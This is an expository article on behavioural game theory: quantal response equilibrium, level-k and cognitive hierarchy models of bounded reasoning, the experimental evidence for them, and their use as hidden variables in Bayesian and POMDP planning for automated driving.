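# Behavioural game theory models of human bounded reasoning and error, and their use as hidden variables in planning

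## Rational play, human departures from it, and hidden variables

Behavioural game theory, a field between economics and psychology, studies how people choose when each person's result depends on what the others do. It grew out of experiments in which people departed, often in the same direction, from what the standard theory of rational play predicts. Its models assume that people make mistakes and think only a few steps ahead about each other, rather than reasoning flawlessly. Researchers in robotics and automated driving have borrowed these models because a machine that shares a road or a workspace with people has to predict what they will do. The machine cannot directly observe how far ahead a person thinks or how error-prone that person is, so it has to infer both from the person's behaviour.

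In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for every player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number representing how much the player values that outcome, and experimenters usually pay it in money. Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins when the two choices match and the other wins when they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose, so each player should choose each action with probability one half.

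A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the player believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium, which carries the name of the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies in which each player best responds to the others' actual strategies. For two players with strategies p* and q*, and with u₁ for the first player's expected payoff, the condition is

u₁(p*, q*) ≥ u₁(p, q*) for every strategy p,

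and the same must hold for the second player. Nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

The second definition drops the word "believes" and adds the assumption that players' beliefs are correct. Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, list three assumptions: players form expectations about one another, each chooses the best action given those expectations, and the expectations are accurate in a probabilistic sense. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, reduce these to two, that people best respond to their beliefs and that their beliefs are correct. Either assumption can fail alone, since a player may forecast an opponent well and then choose badly, or choose perfectly on a bad forecast.

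The assumption that players hold correct beliefs is easiest to defend when they have played a game many times and seen what others do. Most models in this field are designed for initial play, where the assumption is hardest to defend because someone meeting a game for the first time has only introspection to go on.

### The traveller's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu introduced a game in 1994 that challenges both assumptions. An airline has lost identical antiques belonging to two travellers, and it asks each of them, separately, to claim a value. It pays each traveller the lower claim, then adds a reward R for the one who claimed less and deducts a penalty R from the one who claimed more.

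In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had 50 students from economics classes at the University of Virginia play this game. Each student chose a whole number of cents from 180 to 300. If one chose 210 and the other 250, the first received 210 + R and the second 210 − R.

The equilibrium follows from eliminating claims one at a time. If the other player claims 300, matching that claim earns 300, but claiming 299 earns 299 + R, which is more whenever R exceeds 1. If the other player claims less than 300, claiming 300 incurs the penalty, which some lower claim would avoid. No belief about the other player makes 300 a best response, so a rational player will not choose it. A player who knows the other is rational can therefore expect a claim of at most 299, and the same argument then eliminates 299. After 120 steps only 180 is left, and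 it is the unique Nash equilibrium for every R above 1.

The size of the penalty R strongly affected the students' claims. Each student played once with R = 180 and once with R = 5, with other games in between, and the experimenters alternated the order. With the larger penalty, close to 80 percent claimed the minimum of 180, and the average claim was 201. With the smaller penalty, about the same share claimed the maximum of 300, and the average was 280. This is probably because a high claim risks less when R is small. Against someone who claims 180, a claim of 300 earns 175 cents when R is 5, only five cents less than matching the low claim, but it earns nothing when R is 180.

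The claims of 300 directly contradict the assumption of optimal choice, because no belief could justify them if the students wanted to earn as much as possible. About forty students made this mistake, which cost them four cents against another claim of 300. The evidence about beliefs comes from the minority in the other treatment who claimed more than 180. Nearly four in five students there claimed 180, so for the average to reach 201, the rest must have claimed well over 250 on average. Most of the time, such a claim earned them nothing, while a claim of 180 would have earned them 180 cents. They may have made such a costly slip, but it seems more likely that they wrongly predicted what the others would claim.

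Departures from equilibrium can persist with practice. Goeree and Holt also report an earlier experiment with repeated play and changing partners, in which claims could range from 80 to 200. With R = 5, the average claim rose from about 180 to 196 by the fifth round, moving further from the equilibrium of 80. With R = 80, it ended at 81. Game theorists also depart from equilibrium, which is hard to attribute to ignorance of the theory. In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit a strategy and their belief about their opponents' average strategy. Very few expected and played the equilibrium, and a fifth played the cooperative claim.

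An observer who sees only actions has to infer the beliefs behind them, so some experimenters also ask players what they believe. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 two-person games with three actions each and state what they expected their opponents to do. On average, people failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with about two thirds if they had chosen at random. Their stated beliefs also showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did, as if they had looked at the game differently in the two tasks. Rey-Biel, in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found behaviour much closer to the standard assumptions in ten games of the same size, where 67.2 percent of actions were best responses to stated beliefs and 70.2 percent coincided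 with the equilibrium. How far people depart from best response and equilibrium play evidently depends on the choice of games.

A researcher who asks for a belief only once cannot tell whether that belief varies. In the 2024 version of their paper, Friedman and Ward asked the same people for their beliefs about the same game five times, without telling them any results. A person's stated probabilities ranged over 23 percentage points on average. Friedman and Ward then calculated what each person would have done without noise in beliefs, and separately without noise in actions. The two calculations differed from the observed choices by about the same amount, so they judged the two sources of noise equally important. They also found that beliefs were biased, although people correctly predicted the direction in which behaviour would shift from one game to another.

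### Shallow reasoning, error and other goals

People can depart from equilibrium for at least three reasons. First, they may reason about others only to a limited depth. Hardly anyone performs 120 eliminations, and economists describe the limit by a number of steps, called the level or k. Second, people may make errors in choosing, more often when an error reduces their payoff only slightly. A number called the precision, λ, measures how strongly their choices follow differences in payoff. Third, they may want something other than money for themselves, such as a fair division or a safe return.

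*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compared five behavioural models on ten published data sets. It concluded that limited depth of reasoning and error appear to be independent, since a model with both predicted better than models with only one. Although the focus here is on depth and error, players' other goals matter because they can be mistaken for either. For example, an observer who assumes selfish players would record a mistake if two travellers who care as much about each other's earnings as about their own both claimed 300. Those claims are rational for them, because the reward and the penalty cancel out between them and a pair of claims at 300 brings in the most money.

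Changing the payoffs can sometimes expose the confusion. Travellers with that much concern for each other would claim 300 at either penalty, yet the Virginia students moved to 180 when the penalty rose. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* varied each player's own R and the opponent's R separately. Changing only a player's own R affected claims as much as changing both together. Raising only the opponent's R still lowered claims when the player's own R was low. This second result is hard to interpret because the opponent's R does not affect the player's own earnings at any pair of claims. Players who respond to it must either be predicting what the opponent will now do or care about what the opponent earns.

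Goeree and Holt tried a fairness explanation on a version of matching pennies in which they raised one of the row player's payoffs from 80 to 320 cents and left the column player's payoffs unchanged. In equilibrium, the row player should still choose each action half the time, because that keeps the column player indifferent. If the column player also resents large gaps in earnings, the row player should choose the action with the 320-cent payoff less than half the time. But 96 percent of row players chose it. Fairness therefore cannot explain this result, although it did fit the results of some sequential games in their study.

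Attitudes to risk are harder to set aside. In the 2019 version of their experiment, Friedman and Ward found ranges of beliefs for which people in one role chose the action with the higher expected payoff less often than the alternative. In those ranges, the action with the higher expected payoff was also more likely to pay zero. The payoffs were chances of winning a prize, so caution about money should have played no part, but the choices made sense if people valued each extra point less than the one before. In the 2024 version, Friedman and Ward compared the actions by expected utility instead, and people did choose the better action more often. The same behaviour can therefore count as systematic error or sensible choice, depending on what the analyst assumes people want.

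### Planning with a hidden variable

Departures from equilibrium matter in practice to anyone who has to act alongside other people. Goeree and Holt point out that one cannot defend equilibrium as mere advice for rational players, because the best way to play depends on how others actually play. In their experiment with the small penalty, a student who followed the theory and claimed 180 cents could earn at most 185. Four in five students claimed 300, so a claim of 299 would have earned at least 278 on average.

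To exploit this a planner needs to know what sort of person it faces. Depth and precision are latent variables: they affect behaviour, nobody can observe them, and the planner must infer them from what it can observe. The tool for that is Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, the probability of each possibility before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given possibility were true. Multiplying the two for each possibility, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

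P(type | evidence) = P(evidence | type) × P(type) / P(evidence).

A driver who wants to merge cannot see whether the driver already in the lane will yield. Suppose 60 percent of drivers are yielding and the rest are stubborn, and that when the merging car edges towards the line, a yielding driver slows down 80 percent of the time and a stubborn one 20 percent. If the other car slows, the weights are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for yielding and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for stubborn, so the probability that its driver is yielding rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 86 percent. If it slows again when the merging car edges over a second time, and the two reactions are independent given the driver's type, the probability reaches 96 percent.

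The driver must also choose an action, and the standard formal model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its state contains everything that matters for what happens next, here the positions and speeds of both cars and the other driver's type. The available actions are to merge, edge over or drop back. A transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. An observation is what the driver perceives, such as the other car slowing, and an observation model gives its probability in each state. A reward is a number that rates each action in each state.

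Since the planner cannot see the whole state, it acts on a belief state, its probability distribution over the possible states. After an action a and an observation o it updates the belief b to b′:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum updates the old belief to account for the effects of the action, and the factor in front of it is the likelihood of the new observation. If the hidden variable is a driver's type that never changes, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. A solution to a POMDP is a policy that assigns an action to every belief state so as to maximize the expected total reward.

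Let a merge be worth 10 if the other driver yields and −100 if not, let each nudge subtract 1, and let dropping back be worth 0. Merging at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. This rises to about −6 after one encouraging reaction and 5.6 after two. A plan to nudge up to twice, and merge only if the other car slows both times, has an expected value of 0.68 from the start, including the deductions for nudging. That is slightly better than dropping back. The nudges help only because the other car's reactions can change what the merging driver does next.

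This estimate is sensitive to errors in the two likelihoods. If stubborn drivers slow down 40 percent of the time, perhaps for unrelated reasons, seeing the driver slow down twice raises the probability of yielding only to 86 percent, and the merge that looked worth 5.6 is worth about −6. A planner can instead replace "yielding" and "stubborn" with values of depth and precision, and use a model of human play from behavioural game theory to calculate the probability of each action for each value.

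Researchers disagree about nearly every part of this scheme. They dispute whether people are limited by how many steps they reason, by noise in their choices, or by a mixture that varies with the game and the stakes. It is also unsettled whether someone who reasons two steps ahead today will do so tomorrow in a different game, as a planner assumes when it reuses its estimate of that person. Even a stable trait may be impossible to measure if shallow thinking, noise and unusual goals lead to the same choices. Researchers also dispute whether modelling these limits improves plans at all, since a better model of the other driver doesn't help a planner that would have done the same thing without it.

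## Errors that become rarer as they cost more

One side in the dispute over depth and noise holds that people understand the games they play but choose imperfectly. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) built a theory on this idea in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. Their players choose better actions more often than worse ones and expect everyone else to do the same.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to psychology experiments that asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People seldom erred when the difference was large, but did little better than chance when it was tiny. The theory replaces the difference in brightness or loudness with a difference in expected payoff.

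### The logit formula

Economists call this kind of choice a quantal response, and they usually give it the logit form. If u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, given what the player believes about the others, the probability of choosing a is

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions and λ is the precision. With only two actions, a and b, the probability depends on the difference between their payoffs:

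P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[u(a) − u(b)])).

At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the player chooses all actions equally often, regardless of their payoffs. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of the best action goes to 1 and the quantal response becomes a best response. At λ = 1, a player picks the worse of two actions 27 percent of the time if its payoff is one unit lower, and 5 percent of the time if it is three units lower. Adding the same amount to every payoff does not change these probabilities. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so a value of λ means little without the units of the payoffs.

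The formula also follows from an assumption about what goes on inside the player. Suppose the player does maximise, but maximises the expected payoff plus a random disturbance, ε(a)/λ. The player then chooses a over b when

ε(b) − ε(a) < λ[u(a) − u(b)].

If the disturbances are independent draws from the same extreme-value distribution, which has the shape of a lopsided bell curve, the logit formula gives the exact probability that this inequality holds. Normally distributed disturbances produce a very similar curve, the probit.

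This "random utility" derivation does not specify what the disturbance is. It may be a mistake in calculating the payoffs. It may also be something the player cares about that the analyst has not measured, such as envy or a dislike of risk, and if so, the player has made no mistake. Goeree and colleagues note that economists more often take the second view.

### An equilibrium of noisy players

A quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, keeps Nash equilibrium's assumption that players have correct beliefs but replaces best response with quantal response. Each player responds quantally to the others' actual choice probabilities, which include their noise. A QRE is a fixed point, meaning that if the players' choice probabilities are put into the formula as beliefs, the same probabilities come out as choices. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists, and that logit QREs approach Nash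 equilibria as the noise disappears.

The following version of matching pennies shows what difference this makes. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row chooses Top with probability p, and Column chooses Left with probability q. Row expects 4q from Top and 1 − q from Bottom, so Top is better by 5q − 1. Column expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so Left is better by 1 − 2p.

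In a Nash equilibrium both differences must be zero, because a player who strictly preferred one action would always choose it, and the other player could exploit that. Column therefore chooses Left 20 percent of the time and Row chooses Top 50 percent of the time. Row's large payoff affects only Column's behaviour, as in Goeree and Holt's version.

A logit QRE has to satisfy two equations at once:

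p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(5q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p))).

They have no neat algebraic solution, but at λ = 1 one can find it by going back and forth between them. If Column chooses Left half the time, Top is better by 1.5 and Row chooses it 82 percent of the time. Against that, Column chooses Left only 35 percent of the time, which brings Top down to 68 percent, which brings Left up to 41 percent. The swings shrink until Top settles at 72 percent and Left at 39 percent. Other values of λ give other equilibria:

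| λ | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 3 | 68% | 25% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% |
| ∞ (Nash) | 50% | 20% |

Row's own payoff matters now because neither player has to be indifferent. Row chooses Top more than half the time only if Top has the higher expected payoff, and Column avoids Left only to the extent that Row favours Top. Column's noisy shift away from Left therefore never fully removes Top's advantage. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) proved for a similar game, without using the logit formula, that Row chooses Top more often when Row's large payoff rises. If Row did not, Column would have no reason to choose Left less often. Top would then be more attractive than before, because Left would be at least as likely and Top would pay more against it. Row would therefore choose Top more often, which contradicts the assumption.

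People in experiments respond to their own payoffs in this way, as did the 96 percent of Goeree and Holt's row players who chose the 320-cent action. QRE predicts the direction of this shift correctly, but the size is harder to explain. In the game above, QRE with the same λ for both players predicts Top at most about 73 percent of the time. Even in the more lopsided game in Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's 2018 paper, with a large payoff of 10 and other payoffs of 1 or 2, the maximum is about 90 percent. Goeree and Holt's experiment used different payoffs from either game, so the comparison is rough. Still, their students had no practice to teach them what column players do. A row player who expected an even split between the columns would see a big advantage in the 320-cent action and would not allow for column players avoiding the 320-cent outcome.

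QRE seems to do better when people play repeatedly with changing partners. In the game with the payoff of 10, Nash equilibrium predicts that people will choose Top 50 percent of the time and Right 90 percent of the time. Goeree and colleagues show that, on average, people chose Top more often than this and Right less often. QRE, with a λ estimated from this game and one other, predicts both deviations, though not their exact sizes.

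### When noise feeds on itself

In these games noise moves the prediction a moderate distance from Nash equilibrium, but in others, such as the traveller's dilemma, the distance can be very large. When the penalty is small, players lose little by claiming too much, so some of them do. Their high claims reduce what others lose by claiming a lot, which pushes claims up further. According to the 2005 paper by Goeree and colleagues, for some penalties the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom of the range while the logit QRE puts almost all the probability near the top. When the penalty is large, players lose more by claiming a lot, and the same process pushes claims down. Real claims change with the penalty in a similar way.

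Noise can also determine whether players can sustain cooperation. Suppose three players each choose high or low effort. High effort lowers a player's payoff by 0.4, but raises it by 1 if both of the others also choose high effort. If each of the others does so with probability p, the expected payoff from high effort exceeds that from low effort by p² − 0.4. At λ = 10 there is a QRE in which players choose high effort more than 99 percent of the time, another in which they do so about 2 percent of the time, and a third in between. At λ = 5, where choices are noisier, only one QRE remains, and players choose high effort about 13 percent of the time because the others are too likely to choose low effort.

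Getting a single prediction from the theory requires choosing among such equilibria. Wright and Leyton-Brown follow the usual practice of starting from random play at λ = 0 and tracing the equilibrium continuously as λ rises.

### Players who differ in precision

So far everyone has had the same λ. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, treat precision as a skill that varies from person to person. In their heterogeneous QRE, players know their own λ and know how λ is distributed among the others, but cannot observe any particular opponent's value. What they face is the average over the distribution f:

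σ(a) = ∫ P(a | λ) f(λ) dλ.

Suppose that half the players in each role of the matching-pennies game choose at random and the other half have λ = 3. In equilibrium, the row players with λ = 3 choose Top 92 percent of the time, and the column players with λ = 3 choose Left 22 percent of the time. The averages across all players are 71 percent for Top and 36 percent for Left. If everyone had λ = 1.2, the averages would be almost the same, at 73 and 37 percent. Total choice counts from one game may therefore be very weak evidence of how much players differ in λ.

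Truncated QRE also changes players' beliefs. Players know the true proportions of less precise people but assume that nobody exceeds a certain precision, a ceiling that rises with their own λ. Rogers and colleagues defend this assumption partly with evidence that people overrate their relative skill. If the precise players in the example believe that everyone else chooses at random, the precise row players choose Top 99 percent of the time. The precise column players expect the same payoff from Left and Right, so they choose each half the time. In one limiting case, where everyone except the random players becomes perfectly precise, truncated QRE becomes the cognitive hierarchy, a model of limited depth of reasoning.

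Rogers and colleagues fitted these models to the choices of 74 students from two Californian universities in 17 games. Letting λ vary while keeping beliefs correct did not significantly improve the fit in any single game. When the same parameters had to cover all the games, the improvement was significant but small. Truncated QRE fitted better than ordinary QRE in 15 of the 17 games. It has an extra parameter, which makes a good fit easier, but the pattern suggests that assuming accurate beliefs harms ordinary QRE's fit more than assuming a single λ does.

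### Games with several moves

McKelvey and Palfrey extended the theory to sequential games in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). Their agent QRE treats each decision as if a separate agent made it, with newly drawn disturbances, even when the same person moves more than once. When players can see all earlier moves, one solves the game backwards. The last mover responds quantally to known payoffs, the resulting probabilities determine the expected payoff of each action for the previous mover, and so on back to the first move.

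The centipede game is a standard example. Two players alternate, and each can either pass or end the game by taking the larger share of a growing sum. Suppose A can take at once, which gives A $4 and B $1. If A passes, B can take, which gives A $2 and B $8. If B passes too, A gets $16 and B gets $4. A perfectly rational B takes, so a rational A who expects this takes first. Now suppose both players have λ = 0.4 per dollar. B gets $4 more by taking than by passing, so B takes 83 percent of the time and passes 17 percent. Passing then gives A an average of 0.83 × 2 + 0.17 × 16, or about $4.35, which is more than the $4 from taking. A passes slightly more than half the time, though A would earn more on average by always passing. Goeree and colleagues report that in longer laboratory versions, fewer than 10 percent of players take at the first opportunity.

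### Can the theory fail?

A theory that allows for error may fit any behaviour. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that QRE can reproduce any choice probabilities in any single game, as long as every action has a positive probability and the analyst may choose the distribution of the disturbances freely. The analyst need only let the disturbances have different distributions for different actions, or let them share one distribution but depend on each other.

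The 2005 paper by Goeree and colleagues gives a method for building a model in which people usually pick the worse option. For example, suppose one option pays 1 and another pays 2, and an analyst wants the model to predict that people pick the worse one 90 percent of the time. The analyst gives the better option no disturbance and the worse one a disturbance of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. This disturbance looks like harmless noise because it averages zero, but it makes the worse option seem to be worth 3 nine times out of ten.

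Haile and colleagues argued that a good fit in one game is informative only to the extent that the analyst's assumptions about the noise rule out some patterns of behaviour. They did not conclude that QRE is wrong. Most applications assume independent, identically distributed noise, which rules out some patterns, but how many depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, a logit QRE can match any rate of cooperation below one half.

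Goeree and colleagues replied by placing conditions directly on behaviour. In a regular QRE, every action has a positive probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with payoffs. An action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same. Players also choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones. This last condition excludes the rigged example. In one asymmetric matching-pennies game, only 16.7 percent of possible combinations of choice probabilities satisfy the conditions, whatever the formula. Requiring the logit form with one λ for both players shrinks this area to a curve.

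Comparing several games gives a stricter test, provided the analyst keeps the noise the same across them. Results are mixed. Haile and colleagues cite work in which one distribution of disturbances accounts for how claims in the traveller's dilemma change with the penalty. But they observe that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each treatment, and they cite a study that formally tested a fixed distribution and rejected it. Another study found that asymmetric games of matching pennies needed a different λ for each role. In their 2018 paper, Goeree and colleagues show that a single value, λ = 0.4, comes close to observed behaviour in two experiments. It predicts about 22 percent cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where the observed rate was 20 to 25 percent. In a game where each player would like the other to give way, it predicts that players give way about 40 percent of the time,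 compared with 37 percent observed and 25 percent in Nash equilibrium. They warn that there is no general reason to expect a λ from one experiment to work in another.

Some of the same researchers have since tried to do without a formula. In 2018 Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed M equilibrium, which has no λ and makes no assumption about disturbances. It requires only that players choose actions more often the better they believe them to be, and that their beliefs, even if inaccurate, rank their actions in the same order as the other players' true choices would. In the game worked through above, M equilibrium allows any frequency of Top between 50 and 100 percent and any frequency of Left between 20 and 50 percent. Row may badly misjudge Column, so long as Row believes Left has more than a 20 percent chance. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, also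 predicts a set of outcomes rather than a point. A set is safer to defend than a curve, but it does not supply the probability of each action, which a planner needs for Bayes' rule.

Even these weak conditions can fail. One of the 17 games that Rogers and colleagues used is the game worked through above, with every payoff multiplied by ten and increased by ten, and with Bottom and Right each listed twice, which gives the players no new options. Row players chose Top 78 percent of the time, and column players chose Left 71 percent of the time. Against those row players, Left earned 12.2 on average, while either copy of Right would have earned 17.8. The column players therefore chose the worst action most often, which contradicts M equilibrium as well as regular QRE at every λ.

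The logit formula has a known weakness with duplicate actions, because it gives each copy its own share of the probability. The best-fitting QRE predicted only 51 percent for Top and 33 percent for Left. This weakness cannot explain why Left was so popular. Left is the best choice for someone who expects Row to pick at random among the three listed actions, since it then earns an average of 16.7, compared with 13.3 for Right. The column players may have made this simple guess about Row and chosen sensibly given it.

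## A limited number of reasoning steps

A second group of theories explains most departures from equilibrium like the column players' choice of Left, as good replies to inaccurate predictions of what others will do. In these theories, people choose the best or nearly the best action given their beliefs, but those beliefs rest on a simplified picture of the other players. Many people simplify in the same few ways, so their beliefs are wrong in regular ways and an observer can predict their choices.

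The best known of these theories is the level-k model, which grew out of work by Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel in the mid-1990s. It starts from a level-0 player, who does not think about the others at all. Researchers usually assume that this player picks every action with equal probability. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. If s₀ is the behaviour assumed for level 0 and BR(s) is the best response to s, then

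s_k = BR(s_{k−1}) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Everyone above level 0 therefore assumes that the others reason exactly one step less. The calculation is also simpler than for an equilibrium, where beliefs and choices have to agree with each other, because one works out level 1, then level 2, and stops. In the game with the duplicate actions, a level-1 row player chooses Top and a level-1 column player chooses Left, as most players did. A level-2 column player would have expected Top and chosen Right.

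### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the standard illustration, each member of a group chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so no one has a reason to guess above 66.7. Repeating the argument, as in the traveller's dilemma, rules out every number except 0, the unique Nash equilibrium.

A level-1 player expects the others to guess randomly, with an average of 50, and guesses two thirds of that, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, ignoring the small effect of the player's own guess on the average.

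In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this version in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks, about $13 at the time. Another 48 people played with a multiplier of one half, and 51 with four thirds. Nobody guessed 0 in the first round when the multiplier was one half or two thirds. The average first-round guess with two thirds was 36.7, and the median was 33.

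Nagel tested whether the guesses clustered at the predicted steps by drawing an interval around each step, such as 30 to 37 for level 1 and 20 to 25 for level 2, and comparing the number of guesses in these intervals with the number in the gaps between them. Almost half of the guesses fell in those two intervals, few fell between them, and no more than a tenth were at level 3 or above. The clusters moved when the multiplier changed, as expected if people start from 50 and multiply by it at each step.

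Players would not have done better by thinking further ahead. The best guess in the two-thirds sessions was about 25, at the edge of the level-2 interval, and a player who guessed the equilibrium would have lost.

The same groups played four rounds, and Nagel announced the results after each one. By the last round, the median guess in the two-thirds sessions had fallen from around 30 to between 3 and 10. Nagel found little sign that people had learned to reason more steps ahead. When steps are counted from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth throughout. People seem to have moved their starting point, and they mostly adjusted their next guess in the direction that would have done better in the last round.

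Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, argue that spikes like Nagel's suggest a few distinct rules, with different people following different ones, rather than equilibrium play with noise added or quantal response equilibrium. But they also point out that these rules cannot be identified from guesses in Nagel's game. For example, a player might rule out guesses above 66.7, expect the others to choose at random from what is left, and respond to their average of 33.3 by guessing 22.2. A level-2 player makes the same guess by different reasoning.

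### Allowing for a mixture of opponents

It seems odd that a level-2 player should expect to meet only level-1 players. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong removed this assumption in 2004 with the cognitive hierarchy, in which each player best responds to a mixture of all lower levels. They gave the levels a Poisson distribution, so that the share of players at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

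where the single parameter τ is the average number of steps. Each level is τ/k times as common as the one below it, so high levels soon become rare. A level-k player knows the true proportions of the levels below k but overlooks everyone at level k or higher. The weight this player gives to a lower level h is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)].

At τ = 1.5, level 1 is one and a half times as common as level 0. A level-2 player therefore gives level 0 a weight of 0.4 and level 1 a weight of 0.6, expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player weighs all three lower levels and guesses 23.9.

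| Level | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

Guesses approach 0 as the level rises in the level-k model, but in the cognitive hierarchy model they never fall below about 22.3 at this value of τ, because even the highest-level players expect some people to guess at random. With only one parameter, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts an average guess of 33.5, close to the 36.7 that Nagel observed. It fits the distribution of guesses less well, predicting that a quarter of the players will guess 26.7, which falls between Nagel's two main clusters. A larger τ would move that guess closer to the lower cluster, and researchers have re-estimated τ many times since.

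### Games designed to expose the steps

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) set out to design a game that would make it natural for people to count steps of reasoning and hard for them to reason in other ways. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an additional 20 shekels.

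Requesting 20 is the obvious starting point because it brings in the most money for a player who ignores what the other player might do. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on. The level-1 request is 19 even if level 0 picks at random. Players at higher levels also don't need to be certain about their opponents. A player who expects more than 52.5 percent of the others to request 19, and the rest to request 20, should request 18.

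The players were 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. The table compares their requests with the Nash equilibrium, in which players randomise.

| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 6–9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Students | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |

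Three quarters of the students requested 19, 18 or 17 shekels, which take one, two and three steps of reasoning respectively. Against these opponents a request of 17 was the most profitable, earning 23 shekels on average, so the most common depth of reasoning was also a good one, as in Nagel's game. Most students who requested less than 17 had not reasoned further. When Arad and Rubinstein asked for explanations afterwards, many of these students said they had guessed, and only one described four steps of reasoning. Almost everyone who chose 18 or 19, and 77 percent of those who chose 17, described a chain of replies starting from 20.

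The best-fitting Poisson cognitive hierarchy model had an average of 2.36 reasoning steps. The students' explanations did not mention mixtures of opponents, but Arad and Rubinstein acknowledge that someone who writes that "most" people will request 19 may also expect a few to request 20.

A single choice gives little evidence about the person who made it. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had each of 88 people play 16 different guessing games, with a new partner each time and no feedback. Each player had a lower limit, an upper limit and a target, and earned more the closer their guess was to the target multiplied by their partner's guess.

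In one of these games, a player guesses between 300 and 500 with a target of 0.7, and the partner guesses between 100 and 900 with a target of 1.5. A level-1 player expects the partner to guess 500, the middle of the partner's range, and so guesses 350. A level-2 player expects the partner to assume a guess of 400 and respond with 600, and so guesses 420. In equilibrium the player guesses 500. If the partner's target were 1.3, the product of the two targets would fall below one and the equilibrium guess would drop from 500 to 300, while the level-1 guess would stay at 350 and the level-2 guess would fall only to 364. By varying the limits and targets, Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave each rule its own sequence of 16 guesses, which a person would be unlikely to produce by accident.

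Of the 88 people, 43 matched one rule exactly, to the nearest whole number, in at least seven games. Twenty of them were level 1, 12 were level 2 and three were level 3, which together make up 40 percent of the sample. The other eight followed the equilibrium. These exact matches are very clear evidence for distinct rules. They also make it hard to attribute the level-k players' departures from equilibrium to carelessness, caution or concern for the partner, because each of these would have shifted their guesses. The remaining 45 people were harder to classify. Most of them avoided guesses that no belief could justify, so they were probably not choosing at random, but whether level-k reasoning also describes them has to be estimated statistically.

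### Where the reasoning starts

Every level above 0 depends on what the analyst assumes about level 0, even if hardly anyone behaves that way, because level 0 may exist mainly as what level-1 players believe about others. In the two-thirds game, a guess of 30 is roughly one step from 50 but three steps from 100. Nagel could reject 100 as a starting point partly because of the sessions with a multiplier of four thirds. In those sessions, every step from 100 leads back to 100, so starting there can't explain why guesses also clustered around other numbers.

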